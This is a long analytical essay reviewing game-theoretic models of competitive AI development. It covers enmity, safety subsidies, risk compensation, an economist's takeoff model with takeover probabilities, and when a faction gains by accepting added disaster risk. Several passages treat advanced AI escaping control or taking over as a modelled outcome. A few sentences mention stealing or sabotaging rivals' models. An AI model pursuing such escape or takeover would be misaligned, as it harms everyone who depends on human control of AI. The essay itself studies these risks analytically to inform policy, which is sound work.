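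*Safety Not Guaranteed* uses fully autonomous weapons as its example. In 2022, when the paper was written, major militaries had held back from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement might persuade governments that such weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. The paper suggests that researchers could sometimes wait to share results until they have made a large improvement, or work on a less powerful version that states could use instead. But if rivals are already using the dangerous version, waiting prolongs their exposure to a risk that the research could have lowered.

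### The laggard that can't afford to wait

A state's willingness to wait also depends on its position. Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits, which gives it a payoff of 1 − *e*. If it deploys its best available technology, it has a 9% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of having no effect, in which case its rival wins. Its expected payoff from deploying is 0.09 + 0.8(1 − *e*), which is better than waiting whenever enmity (*e*) is above 0.55. A hostile laggard may therefore gamble even though it is more likely to cause a disaster than to win.

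If the same state caught up, it could get similar performance from a technology it understood better, with much less risk. This is why *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a close race safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. A laggard with almost no chance of winning has little reason to gamble, and the overall risk is often lowest when one state is that far behind.

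The leader may also deploy early because it fears what a desperate laggard will do. Winning now removes the chance that its rival causes a disaster later, but the leader risks causing one itself by deploying a technology it doesn't fully control. The laggard's desperation can therefore make both states less careful.

Other countries could in principle reduce the danger by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull away. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn against treating their model as general advice to do either. A little help to a laggard with no real chance of winning may make it just capable enough to gamble. To avoid that, outsiders would have to know the rivals' capabilities and hostility fairly well. In the model, reducing enmity never increases the risk, so it is the safer policy where it is possible.

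In the main model, AI is completely safe at the highest level of knowledge, but real advanced AI might never become that safe. The results are largely similar in a version where even the most knowledgeable state runs a risk. The same two results also hold when a disaster mainly harms the state that causes it, although a state then has no reason to deploy early to prevent its rival's mistakes.

### Does it help to know where the rival stands?

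In the 2013 model, knowledge of capabilities often made a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested this in a race between two states, decided partly by luck. They used the gap rule described above, with performance equal to capability minus safety, and called *m* the *decisiveness* of the race. A state whose lead equals a tenth of the performance lost to complete safety wins 65% of the time at *m* = 6 and 88% of the time at *m* = 20.

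In the main example, enmity is 0.9 and the largest possible gap in capability is 1.44 times the cost of complete safety. Knowing each other's capabilities, rather than only their own, makes the states safer if *m* is below about 6 and less safe if it is above that. The 2013 formulas, which leave no room for luck, give a risk of about 49% whether or not the states know each other's capabilities, so the difference in this example comes entirely from luck.

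Luck changes states' behaviour most when two states know they are equally capable. If luck plays no part, the state that cuts precautions slightly more wins the race, so both keep cutting. When luck also affects who wins, a slightly larger cut improves a state's odds only slightly, and both soon find that cutting further isn't worth the danger. A state that knows only its own capability can't tell whether the race is close. If it is weak, it still hopes its rival is weak too, and a moderate amount of luck changes its behaviour much less.

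Accurate information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up, as two Cold War cases suggest. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States built up quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4, so accurate information earlier might have prevented much of the rush. In contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviets had made more progress than President Eisenhower had thought, and he gave new priority to the delayed American satellite programme.

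These cases support the claim that beliefs about a rival affect how fast a state moves. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a state can build more missiles without skipping precautions on any of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races.

Whether openness would help in AI therefore depends partly on how decisive that race is. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager expected the race to be highly decisive if progress comes from adding computing power to known methods, and less so if researchers still have to search for new algorithms. A company that reveals a strong internal model might then push its rivals to race harder if computing power drives progress, but calm them if new algorithms are needed. Publishing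 a safety method differs because it changes what rivals can do as well as what they know about each other.

Better information also cannot remove the extra risk that arises when the loser's precautions also affect safety and part of the benefit of being careful goes to a rival. In their draft, Emery and colleagues call this a *moral hazard*, which means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the harm. It differs from risk compensation, which is taking more risk because the danger itself has fallen.

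A state that knows it is weak may respond differently. Unless enmity is extreme, it has some reason to take precautions even if it expects to lose, because its carelessness could turn a rival's tolerable victory into a disaster. The most careless states can then be moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win than weak ones. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of this research, therefore advises policymakers to focus on strong developers rather than weak ones, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. It also warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own.

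### Should governments make computing cheaper for careful developers?

Governments could also try to change the race through the price of computing power, which developers need for both safety and performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, examines who should get a subsidy. In their model, each developer splits its spending between safety, which determines the probability of disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes.

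Cheaper computing lets a developer buy more of it for both safety and performance, and the effect on risk depends on whether the extra safety effort outweighs the danger added by better performance. Let α measure how quickly safety grows with spending on it, β how quickly performance grows with spending on it, and θ how much harder performance makes it to stay safe. If a developer doubles its spending on both, its safety is multiplied by 2 to the power α − θβ. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.25 and falls by 29% if θ is 1. This calculation assumes that the developer keeps splitting its budget the same way, but competition may push it to spend a larger share on performance.

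Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, supports subsidizing the developer that cares most about safety when that developer's rival sees almost no risk, but finds it unclear whether this is the right choice otherwise. If the two developers differ only slightly, subsidizing the more careful one can increase the risk, because it strengthens a competitor without adding enough safety.

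The answer also depends on what "careful" means. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a related set of notes, defines the careful developer as the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. The notes conclude that if a government can change the price of computing for only one developer, it is often better to leave the careful one paying relatively more, because a discount would affect that developer's performance more than its safety. This shows that good intentions are a poor guide to who should get cheap computing. It is hardly a reason to tax careful companies, though, since a government can't easily observe the quantities that determine which policy is better.

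A developer that is more careful than its rivals may not stay that way. In *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it against the others, and tighter restrictions make it less useful in the contest. Whenever the players settle on definite choices, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some fear a catastrophe more than others. If developers behave the same way, a subsidy that relies on one of them staying more careful than the rest would fail.

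### Which safety advances lower the total risk?

A safety advance is most likely to help if developers can't convert it into performance. They may already be going as fast as they can, the method may work only on weaker systems, or a common rule may limit performance. In the example with two companies, suppose a rule caps performance at 2, the level they would have chosen anyway. The cap doesn't change the risk at first. If research then halves *k* from 0.10 to 0.05, the risk falls from 20% to 10%, however performance decides the winner. Without the cap, it would have stayed at 20%. Combining a limit on performance with an advance in safety can therefore reduce risk more than either does alone.

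Safety research also helps only if developers adopt it. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* (the probability of catastrophe) argues that reckless laboratories may reject even convincing safety research for financial reasons. If only careful laboratories adopt a costly method, they may lose ground to rivals that release powerful systems with fewer protections. The argument is weaker for methods that cost little or improve the product, because even a reckless company has reasons to use those.

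Nobody has yet tested the main conditions on AI companies: how much extra performance a company takes after a safety advance, how close the leading companies are to their maximum, and whether small leads decide who wins. The improvement in misalignment scores that Rinehart reports suggests that models behave better in tests, but the total risk also depends on how much more powerful the companies make the models and how much they let them do unsupervised. A more direct test would compare companies that adopt an improved safety method with companies that don't, to see whether the adopters shorten their testing, release stronger systems sooner or give them wider access.

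## How much of the prize does the race destroy?

The conflict cost depends on how much risk the race adds and on how much of the prize a faction could have expected without it. If a race ends in disaster half the time, each faction doesn't lose half the prize, because a faction that holds back may still lose to a rival.

### The conflict cost as a formula

With two equally matched factions, each expects (1 − *P*)(1 − *e*/2), where *e* is enmity and *P* is the probability of disaster, which depends on how far they cut their precautions. With *n* factions, rivals take a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the safe victories, so each faction expects

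(1 − *P*)(1 − *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*).

Bova and colleagues use a longer form of the same expression for the average payoff in the 2013 model. The second bracket is a faction's expected payoff if disaster were impossible. With two factions and an enmity of 1, this payoff is 0.50, because each faction has an even chance of winning and values losing at zero. If racing brings a 50% risk of disaster and holding back brings none, racing cuts each faction's expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.25. The conflict cost is a quarter of the prize, or half of what each faction could have expected by holding back.

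Holding back may leave some risk too. If the risk is *P*₀ when all factions hold back and *P*₁ when all race, the conflict cost is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀)(1 − *e*(*n* − 1)/*n*).

The harm from racing depends on how much risk it adds, so it is greatest if caution would have prevented disaster. If restraint in the example still left a 30% risk, holding back would be worth 0.35 to each faction, and racing would reduce that by 0.10. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape control however slowly people build it should therefore think the race does little extra harm, and so should someone who thinks AI is safe at any speed.

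Enmity affects the conflict cost in two opposite ways. Bitter enemies lose less from a given added risk, because some of what they lose in a disaster is the chance that a rival wins, which they hardly valued. But they also cut more precautions, which raises the risk. The second effect is larger when two teams know nothing about capabilities and µ = 1. The risk formula from Armstrong and colleagues then gives a conflict cost of 0 at an enmity of 0.5, about 0.12 at 0.6 and 0.25 at 1.

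Adding teams can reduce each team's loss while raising the total. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster under the same formula is 80%, and each team's value falls from 0.20 to 0.04. Each team loses 0.16, compared with 0.25 when there are two teams, but the total loss rises from 0.50 to 0.80.

Restraint also takes time, and a faction may value a safe future less the later it comes. If the value shrinks at a rate *r* per month, a future that arrives after *T* months is worth exp(−*rT*) times as much as one that arrives now. At 0.25% a month, waiting five more years reduces the value by about 14%.

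### A race measured in months

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated the added risk and the delay for one scenario. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper from November 2026, three AI companies go through a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

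The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forecasting group's proposals for regulation. Its worked example has three leading companies, a full-speed takeoff lasting a year and a half, and a 75% chance that such a takeoff ends in irreversible AI takeover, which regulation could reduce to about 40%. None of these numbers has been measured. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is.

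When the companies in Gan's model race, each puts 45% of its computing power into serving customers, 50% into making AI more capable and 5% into making it safer. Computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles the speed of progress. But AI also helps to improve itself, so by the end of takeoff the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. At full speed, the companies take about 15 months to get halfway through takeoff and 3 more to finish it.

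The danger is misalignment risk, and it has two sources. A company runs some risk in every month that it has a powerful model in use, and some more whenever it trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. The *hazard*, or rate at which disaster strikes, is

λ = [*h* + *k* × (speed of progress)] × exp(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of having a model in use, *k* is the danger of each step up in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* change as capability grows. Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff gives a total, *H*, and the probability of disaster is 1 − exp(−*H*). A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

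Slowing down therefore gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for more months. If safety knowledge never grew, delay would only add exposure, and no company would have a reason to slow down, alone or with others. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge lowers the risk much more than the added exposure raises it. One more month of delay at racing speed lowers *H* by 0.083, which reduces the probability of disaster from 75% to about 73%.

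### Why the companies turn down the extra month

In Gan's model, a disaster destroys all three companies. Otherwise, each company keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as that business. The winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. A company that arrives a year before two rivals who are tied with each other wins leadership 55% of the time instead of 33%.

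A company that arrives a month earlier gains about 0.25% from getting its payoff sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning, or 2.75% in all. But it causes only a third of the extra hazard that all three companies would cause by speeding up together. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by all three would lower *H* by at least about 8.3%, or three times 2.75%.

If the companies instead chose one speed for everybody, the odds of winning wouldn't change, and they would count the whole hazard. They would accept any month of delay that lowered *H* by at least 0.25%. In general, the threshold is *r* under a common rule and

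*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

in a race, where *N* is the number of companies, κ measures how much each month of head start improves the odds, and π is the value of commercial leadership as a share of everything the companies have at stake.

Racing companies put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish takeoff in 18 months and run a 75.0% risk of disaster. If they all followed the rule that is best for them jointly, they would put in only 0.06%, takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would be 5.8%. Capability research would be close to a halt, but computing power grows almost 3,000-fold over those 69 months, so even a tiny share of it eventually finishes the work.

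The conflict cost follows from Gan's payoffs if the prize is defined as what the winner would have after an immediate, perfectly safe takeoff. Each company's expected payoff would then be 0.50 before anyone knew who would win.

| Risk at full speed | What the companies do | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster | Expected value for each company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Race | 18 months | 75% | 0.12 |
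| 75% | Follow the best rule that adds at most a year | 30 months | 47% | 0.25 |
| 75% | Follow the best common rule | 69 months | 5.8% | 0.40 |
| 25% | Race | 18 months | 25% | 0.36 |
| 25% | Follow the best common rule | 48 months | 3.8% | 0.43 |

If racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of disaster, each company loses 0.28 of the prize by racing, or about 70% of what the common rule would have preserved. If the risk is 25%, each loses 0.07, or 16%. Racing is the worse choice in both cases, but the loss is four times as large at the higher estimated risk.

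Gan took the 25% figure from a 2022 forecast of AI takeover by 2100 and regards it as conservatively low, because the forecast also covered futures without a full-speed takeoff. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers range from 5% to 10%. If racing carried a 10% risk, the conflict cost with these payoffs would be at most 0.05 of the prize, even if the alternative were completely safe.

People outside the companies stand to lose more from the race. Someone who doesn't care which company wins has an enmity of 0, and in the 75% case that person loses 0.55 of the value of a safe future, about twice the share that a company loses. Gan's common rule maximises the companies' payoff and leaves out everyone else's losses, so the public might reasonably want an even lower risk.

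The second row of the table is probably the most relevant to a government acting alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A well-chosen delay of that length would roughly double each company's expected value, but the risk of disaster would still be 47%.

### Rivalry or neglect of others?

The companies race because they compete for commercial leadership and because each neglects the harm its own speed does to the others. Gan removed these causes one at a time to find out how much each contributes.

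Suppose first that a lottery decides who wins, so speed no longer improves anyone's odds. Companies then put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk falls from 75% to 12%. The common rule would bring it down to 6%. Ending the contest therefore achieves 91% of the reduction that the rule would, or 63 of 69 percentage points.

If instead the contest continues but each company counts all the hazard it creates, research falls to 3.1% and the risk to 33%. Ending the contest then removes only the remaining 27 percentage points, or 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, ending the contest removes 65% of the gap.

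The order matters because each cause makes the other stronger. A company that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same commercial gain. Without the contest, there is much less to gain, so the same neglect adds less risk. Removing either cause therefore removes most of the risk, and the risk can't be split into a separate share for each. In *The Suicide Region* (2025), another model of a race to human-level AI, the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves. In Gan's model, that change alone would still leave a 33% risk, because companies would keep competing for the market.

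At a full-speed risk of 25%, the contest explains 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first, 20% if he removes it second, and 44% on average. By that average, neglect of others becomes the larger cause, because the danger is smaller and a company that counts only a third of it has little reason to slow down, even with no market to win.

The claim that commercial rivalry drives the race is also partly circular. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Without the contest, the companies would turn down a month of delay only if it lowered *H* by less than 0.75%, so the contest has to account for the rest of the 8.3%. If the contest were half as decisive, they would use 8% of their computing power for research and run a 49% risk. If it were twice as decisive, they would use 95%, the most the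 model allows, and run an 81% risk. Evidence on how much a head start is worth to an AI company would therefore do more to settle the question than further work on the model.

### More safety work, one careful company or open research

A common rule on speed is hard to get, and a weaker measure is to require more safety research. If every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk in a race falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. But the companies also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the extra computing power from their customers. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety requirement would cut the risk to 4.1%. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, covers audits but not speed, so in this model it doesn't weaken the incentive to race.

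This is risk compensation again, and Gan quantifies it. If safety research became 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because companies speed up, the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit, whereas in the previous section's two-company example it could cancel all of it. The AI Futures Project's proposal would limit this response by requiring companies to spend 70% of their computing power on outside customers as well as 25% on safety, which leaves only 5% for capability research.

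One careful company could also slow down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. If the company cuts only to 5%, the risk is 65%, compared with 40% if all three companies were held to that limit.

Rivals slow down in these cases because the cut is large. For small cuts, their response depends on how much commercial leadership is worth. With three companies, rivals slow down if leadership is worth more than three times a company's basic business and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so a small cut has no effect on rivals.

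A third measure, open research, removes both causes of the race. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each company's research then also raises the danger from everybody's AI, so the company weighs the benefit and the danger of progress in the same proportion. In Gan's model, the companies slow to the same 0.06% that the common rule allows. Unusually, free-riding helps here, because few companies will pay for research that gives them no lead.

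Real companies would find this hard to imitate. A company that publishes a few months late keeps a head start for those months, and any private research brings back part of the contest. Gan also doesn't account for foreign rivals reading the published findings. The model covers only AI that escapes its developers' control, so it doesn't count the harm people could do by copying powerful methods.

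### How many companies does it take?

Most of the damage in Gan's model comes from having any competition at all. A single company would have no rival to beat and would bear all the risk it created, so it would choose the same speed as under a common rule and run a 5.8% risk. The risk rises to 53% with two companies, 75% with three, and 81% with four. The increases get smaller partly because four companies already put the maximum 95% of their computing power into capability research.

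Gan assumes that each company keeps its own computing power when another enters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which Gan cites, instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the companies. The risk rises in both models, which makes the result more convincing.

This result does not hold in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who are safe until their activity passes an unknown threshold, beyond which it threatens all of them. In that model, adding players makes everyone less reckless, although the danger still requires at least two competitors. The problem therefore begins with the second competitor in all the models, but they differ on whether a third or fourth makes it worse. Merging some of the leading companies might help less than the drop in their number suggests, unless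 it ended the competition altogether.

The conflict-cost formula compares racing with careful development and leaves out the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI. If a faction values a world without advanced AI at 0.30, a race worth 0.25 leaves it worse off than if the technology had never existed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe a race like this, which destroys more than the whole expected benefit of AI. In their model, once the market passes a critical size, companies race even though they expect reaching human-level AI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company joins in because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it races, so it may as well hope to win.

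Their model gives more reason than Gan's to hope that one company can slow the others. If a company convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Extra resources can also make a market with few companies safer, because the companies spend some of those resources on safety. Both conclusions depend on how companies react to each other's choices, and neither model bases those reactions on observation.

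### Where the numbers break down

Gan's results depend heavily on how quickly safety knowledge grows over time, and the evidence for that rate is a single judgment. The AI Futures Project suggested that the risk might fall to 40% if independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan instead took 40% as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research continuing, and calculated the growth rate from that. If such a pause left the risk above about 49%, no level of commercial rivalry would make racing companies settle on the 50% research share that Gan assumes.

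The model also fails to reproduce the assumed race if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month with powerful models in use is more dangerous and delay is less attractive. In an 18-month takeoff, an extra month adds 2.6% to *H* through exposure and removes 10.8% through extra knowledge. In a 9-month takeoff, those figures are 6.4% and 11.0%. This limitation matters because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for takeoff run from 9 to 18 months. Gan's baseline is at the slow end of that range, and the model fails at the fast end.

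The companies still race in those cases, but faster. If commercial rivalry keeps its baseline strength, companies in a 9-month takeoff raise research to 95%, finish in 7 months and run a 77% risk. A common rule would stretch takeoff to 63 months and cut the risk to 9.8%. The large gap between racing and a common rule is therefore less sensitive to this change than the exact speed of the race is.

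At the other extreme, the calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Companies then have so little to fear that they would put more than half their computing power into capability research even if moving faster gained them nothing. Many researchers in the surveys Gan cites gave estimates below that level, though they were answering a broader question than how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be.

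Another weakness is that each company must choose one research share for the whole takeoff, although three quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff comes in its last three months. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant limit adds most of its delay early, while delay is most useful late, when the risks are higher and AI can help with safety research. A rule that mainly slowed the end of the takeoff might therefore be about as safe with much less than 51 months of delay. The conflict cost would then be larger than in the table, because the alternative to racing would be better.

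In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the level known to be safe, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The companies in Gan's model can't do this, so the model may exaggerate how fast they would go near the end. Competition can even make companies too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that a company may delay its own AI to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense. It also found that a premature rush is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar.

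## How much added risk is winning worth to one faction?

Gan's three companies would all do better if they slowed down together, but each faction controls only its own behaviour. If it expects its rival to keep racing, it may accept some extra danger for a better chance of winning. Most published arguments about this choice concern the United States and China, but the arithmetic is the same for companies and for groups with rival moral views.

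### The break-even test

Let *p* be a faction's chance of winning if there is no disaster, and *r* the probability of a disaster. With the payoffs that Armstrong and colleagues used, a faction with enmity *e* expects

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose that holding back gives the faction a chance *p*₀ of winning at a risk of *r*₀, and that racing lifts the chance to *p*₁. The two choices are equally good if racing adds this much to the risk:

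(1 − *r*₀) × *e*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *e*(1 − *p*₁)).

The faction gains by racing if racing adds less risk than this, and loses if it adds more. This test applies arithmetic to the 2013 paper's payoffs, using illustrative numbers, and does not appear in the paper.

Suppose holding back carries no risk of disaster, and racing carries a risk *r* but lifts the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. At an enmity of 1, the faction expects 0.50 if it holds back and 0.60 × (1 − *r*) if it races, so it breaks even at a risk of 16.7%. At an enmity of 0.2, it expects 0.90 if it holds back, because a rival's victory is nearly as good as its own. Racing without risk would raise that only to 0.92, so a risk of 2.2% cancels the gain.

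The same calculation for larger gains gives the most risk, in percentage points, that a faction should add:

| Enmity | Chance of winning rises from 50% to 60% | From 50% to 75% | From 50% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 14.3 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 10.7 | 23.1 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50 |

A faction that starts level should therefore never raise the risk of disaster by more than half its enmity, even to guarantee victory. The row for 0.75 matches the payoffs in Gan's model.

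Any risk of disaster that remains when a faction holds back lowers these limits, because a better chance of winning is worth something only if no disaster happens. If that risk is 40%, the limit of 16.7 percentage points falls to 10.

For bitter enemies, the acceptable risk also depends heavily on their starting chance of winning. At an enmity of 1, a laggard that could raise its chance from 10% to 20% should accept up to 50 percentage points of added risk, while a leader that could go from 80% to 90% should accept only 11. At an enmity of 0.2, the limits are 2.4 and 2.0 points, so mild rivals have little reason to take on added risk whether they are behind or ahead.

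### How bad would a rival's victory be?

An enmity of 1 is an extreme view if a disaster means human extinction. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that the race is in no nation's interest, describes the outcome that advocates of racing fear most, in which an authoritarian state achieves lasting world domination, abolishes free elections and entrenches totalitarian control. That would be terrible, but most people would still be alive, and later generations might recover some freedom. The paper suggests that extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's decisive advantage. If losing to the adversary is half as bad as extinction, enmity is 0.5.

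The people who decide whether to race may have higher enmity than the people they govern. A ruler who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, if a rival wins may see little difference between losing and a disaster. The political scientist James Fearon makes a related point about nuclear weapons in the collection from Perry World House and RAND: Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power in North Korea than other governments care about ending his family's rule. An ordinary citizen could reasonably accept much less risk than such a ruler would take on the country's behalf.

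Enmity can also exceed 1, a case the 2013 model left out. A government might have enmity that high if it pictured a disaster as an accident that most of its people would survive. At an enmity of 1.5, raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% would justify 37.5 points of added risk. At 2, a faction with even odds expects a payoff of 0, the same as in a disaster, so no level of risk would deter it. Factions that are behind reach this point at lower levels of enmity. A faction with a 10% chance of winning would prefer certain disaster to the ordinary contest once its enmity passed 1.11.

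Enmity might be this high because some futures could be worse than extinction. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how threats could produce such a future. If Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals to get resources from him. If advanced AI let groups make and carry out threats like this on a huge scale, the harm could outweigh everything good about the future.

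This is weak support for racing, though. Threats arise when several groups hold power and bargain, and a rival that dominated everyone would have less need to make them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say they have not studied the problem in depth. A faction that puts its enmity above 1 would need some other reason to think its rival would create a world worse than no world.

### Would coming first be decisive?

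A faction has much less to fear from a rival's victory if coming first doesn't let the rival dominate. Suppose a faction values disaster and domination by its rival at 0, and its own domination at 1. It thinks whoever builds advanced AI first has only a 20% chance of being able to dominate. Otherwise power stays divided, which the faction values at 0.75 whoever is ahead. Being first is then worth 0.8 and being second 0.6. Enmity, the difference divided by the value of being first, is 0.25, compared with 1 if the winner were certain to dominate. To raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the faction should now add at most 2.8 percentage points of disaster risk, down from 16.7.

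Advocates of racing don't all claim the same kind of advantage. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", while *decisive strategic advantage*, a term Nick Bostrom coined, means an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. A country could have clear military superiority and still be unable to impose its will on a nuclear power.

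Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer would get far enough ahead to dominate its rivals. If AI improves gradually, a one-step lead may never be enough. A country might need, for example, AI at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. Turning better AI into military strength would also take time, because an army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

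The side that is behind could also act to close the gap. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, people generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025, while only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. A state that stole a leading model would recover much of its lost ground if it had the skill to run and improve the model. If it couldn't steal one, it might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. But AI might improve the leader's defences, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of this conclusive.

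An intelligence explosion could still produce a large lead quickly, as Shulman and Armstrong expected. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the leader would also have to keep control of the AI, which very fast progress makes harder. So the scenario that offers the largest advantage is also one of the most likely to leave no faction in charge.

Fearon is more sceptical about military domination. To have a nuclear-armed rival at its mercy, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs all at once, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation nobody could rehearse. Even if the leader had a perfect missile shield, a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its cities. Fearon points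 to North Korea, which has 2% of China's population but is quite secure against invasion because it can retaliate.

He concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would change this, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be only one of many problems. His argument is most convincing for states with well-protected nuclear forces. A country without them has more to fear from a rival's lead, so its enmity could be higher. He also expects AI to make biological weapons and mass subversion easier for small groups, which endangers everyone no matter who is ahead.

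Even if Fearon is right about the technology, governments may act as if he were wrong. In another chapter of the collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe a technology can do. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage will behave like one with high enmity, even if no such advantage is possible.

### What if a faction is wrong about its own values?

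A faction may consider a rival's victory worthless because it is certain that its own values are right. Suppose instead that it sees a 60% chance that its own moral view is right, a 30% chance that its rival's is, and a 10% chance that both are wrong. Assume for now that a future built on mistaken values is worth no more than a disaster. The faction's own victory is then worth 0.6 and its rival's 0.3. Its enmity is the difference between these values divided by 0.6, or 0.5, compared with 1 if it were certain. To raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it should add at most 6.25 percentage points of risk, compared with 16.7 if it were certain.

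A faction's enmity falls below 1 only if it thinks its rival might be right, so doubting its own view isn't enough. If it gives its own view a 30% chance of being right and its rival's none, its enmity is still 1, because it sees nothing to gain from the rival's victory. If the chances are 50% and 40%, its enmity is only 0.2.

The assumption that mistaken values ruin everything is probably too harsh, since people with the wrong moral theory can still be healthy and free. If such a future is worth 0.2, the example with chances of 60% and 30% gives an enmity of 0.35 and a limit of 4.1 points.

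A winner's values could also change after victory. MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a nearly ideal future. These readers thought the dictator would use superintelligent advisers to work out what was truly valuable and then pursue it. If that were likely for any human winner, a faction would have little reason to care who won.

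MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that powerful people would come to share the same values. If there is an objectively correct morality, it may seem so strange to them that they would refuse to act on it even if they learned what it was. They might also avoid learning it, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. If there is no objective morality, different people have little reason to end up with the same values. Two people who agreed that only happiness mattered could still disagree about which experiences were happiest and what kinds of minds should have them.

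Wealth may not make winners generous, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Many people want less for themselves once they have plenty, but others could keep wanting more galaxies or bigger monuments.

These doubts may also lead a faction that is sure of its values to conclude that it must win, because it can't rely on its rival to come to share them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this as a general reason to seek power. They think it makes more sense to act as if many different minds would come to agree under good conditions. If they would, the best things a person can do without seeking power achieve more than seeking power would achieve in a world where nobody came to agree.

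MacAskill and Moorhouse's main calculation is about an individual who starts with a billionth of the world's power and might increase it a hundredfold, which would still secure only a tiny part of the future. A superpower or a leading AI company could gain much more, so the calculation is a weaker argument against their racing. If AI systems would also come to agree with humans, an AI that escaped control might create something of value, and a disaster would be less bad than the payoffs assume. A faction has the strongest reason to prefer a human rival to an escaped AI if humans would converge on good values but AIs wouldn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is less plausible than either universal disagreement or broad agreement.

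A faction should also ask who would hold power if its side won. A country's victory might put AI under the control of a few officials or company leaders whose aims most citizens reject. Suppose a faction values its rival's victory at 0.5 and thinks there is a 25% chance that its own victory would end in a takeover no better than the rival winning. Its enmity then falls from 0.5 to 0.43. This is a small change, but a secretive race could make such a takeover more likely, because the public would know less about what its leaders were doing.

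### Could a careful leader make the race safer?

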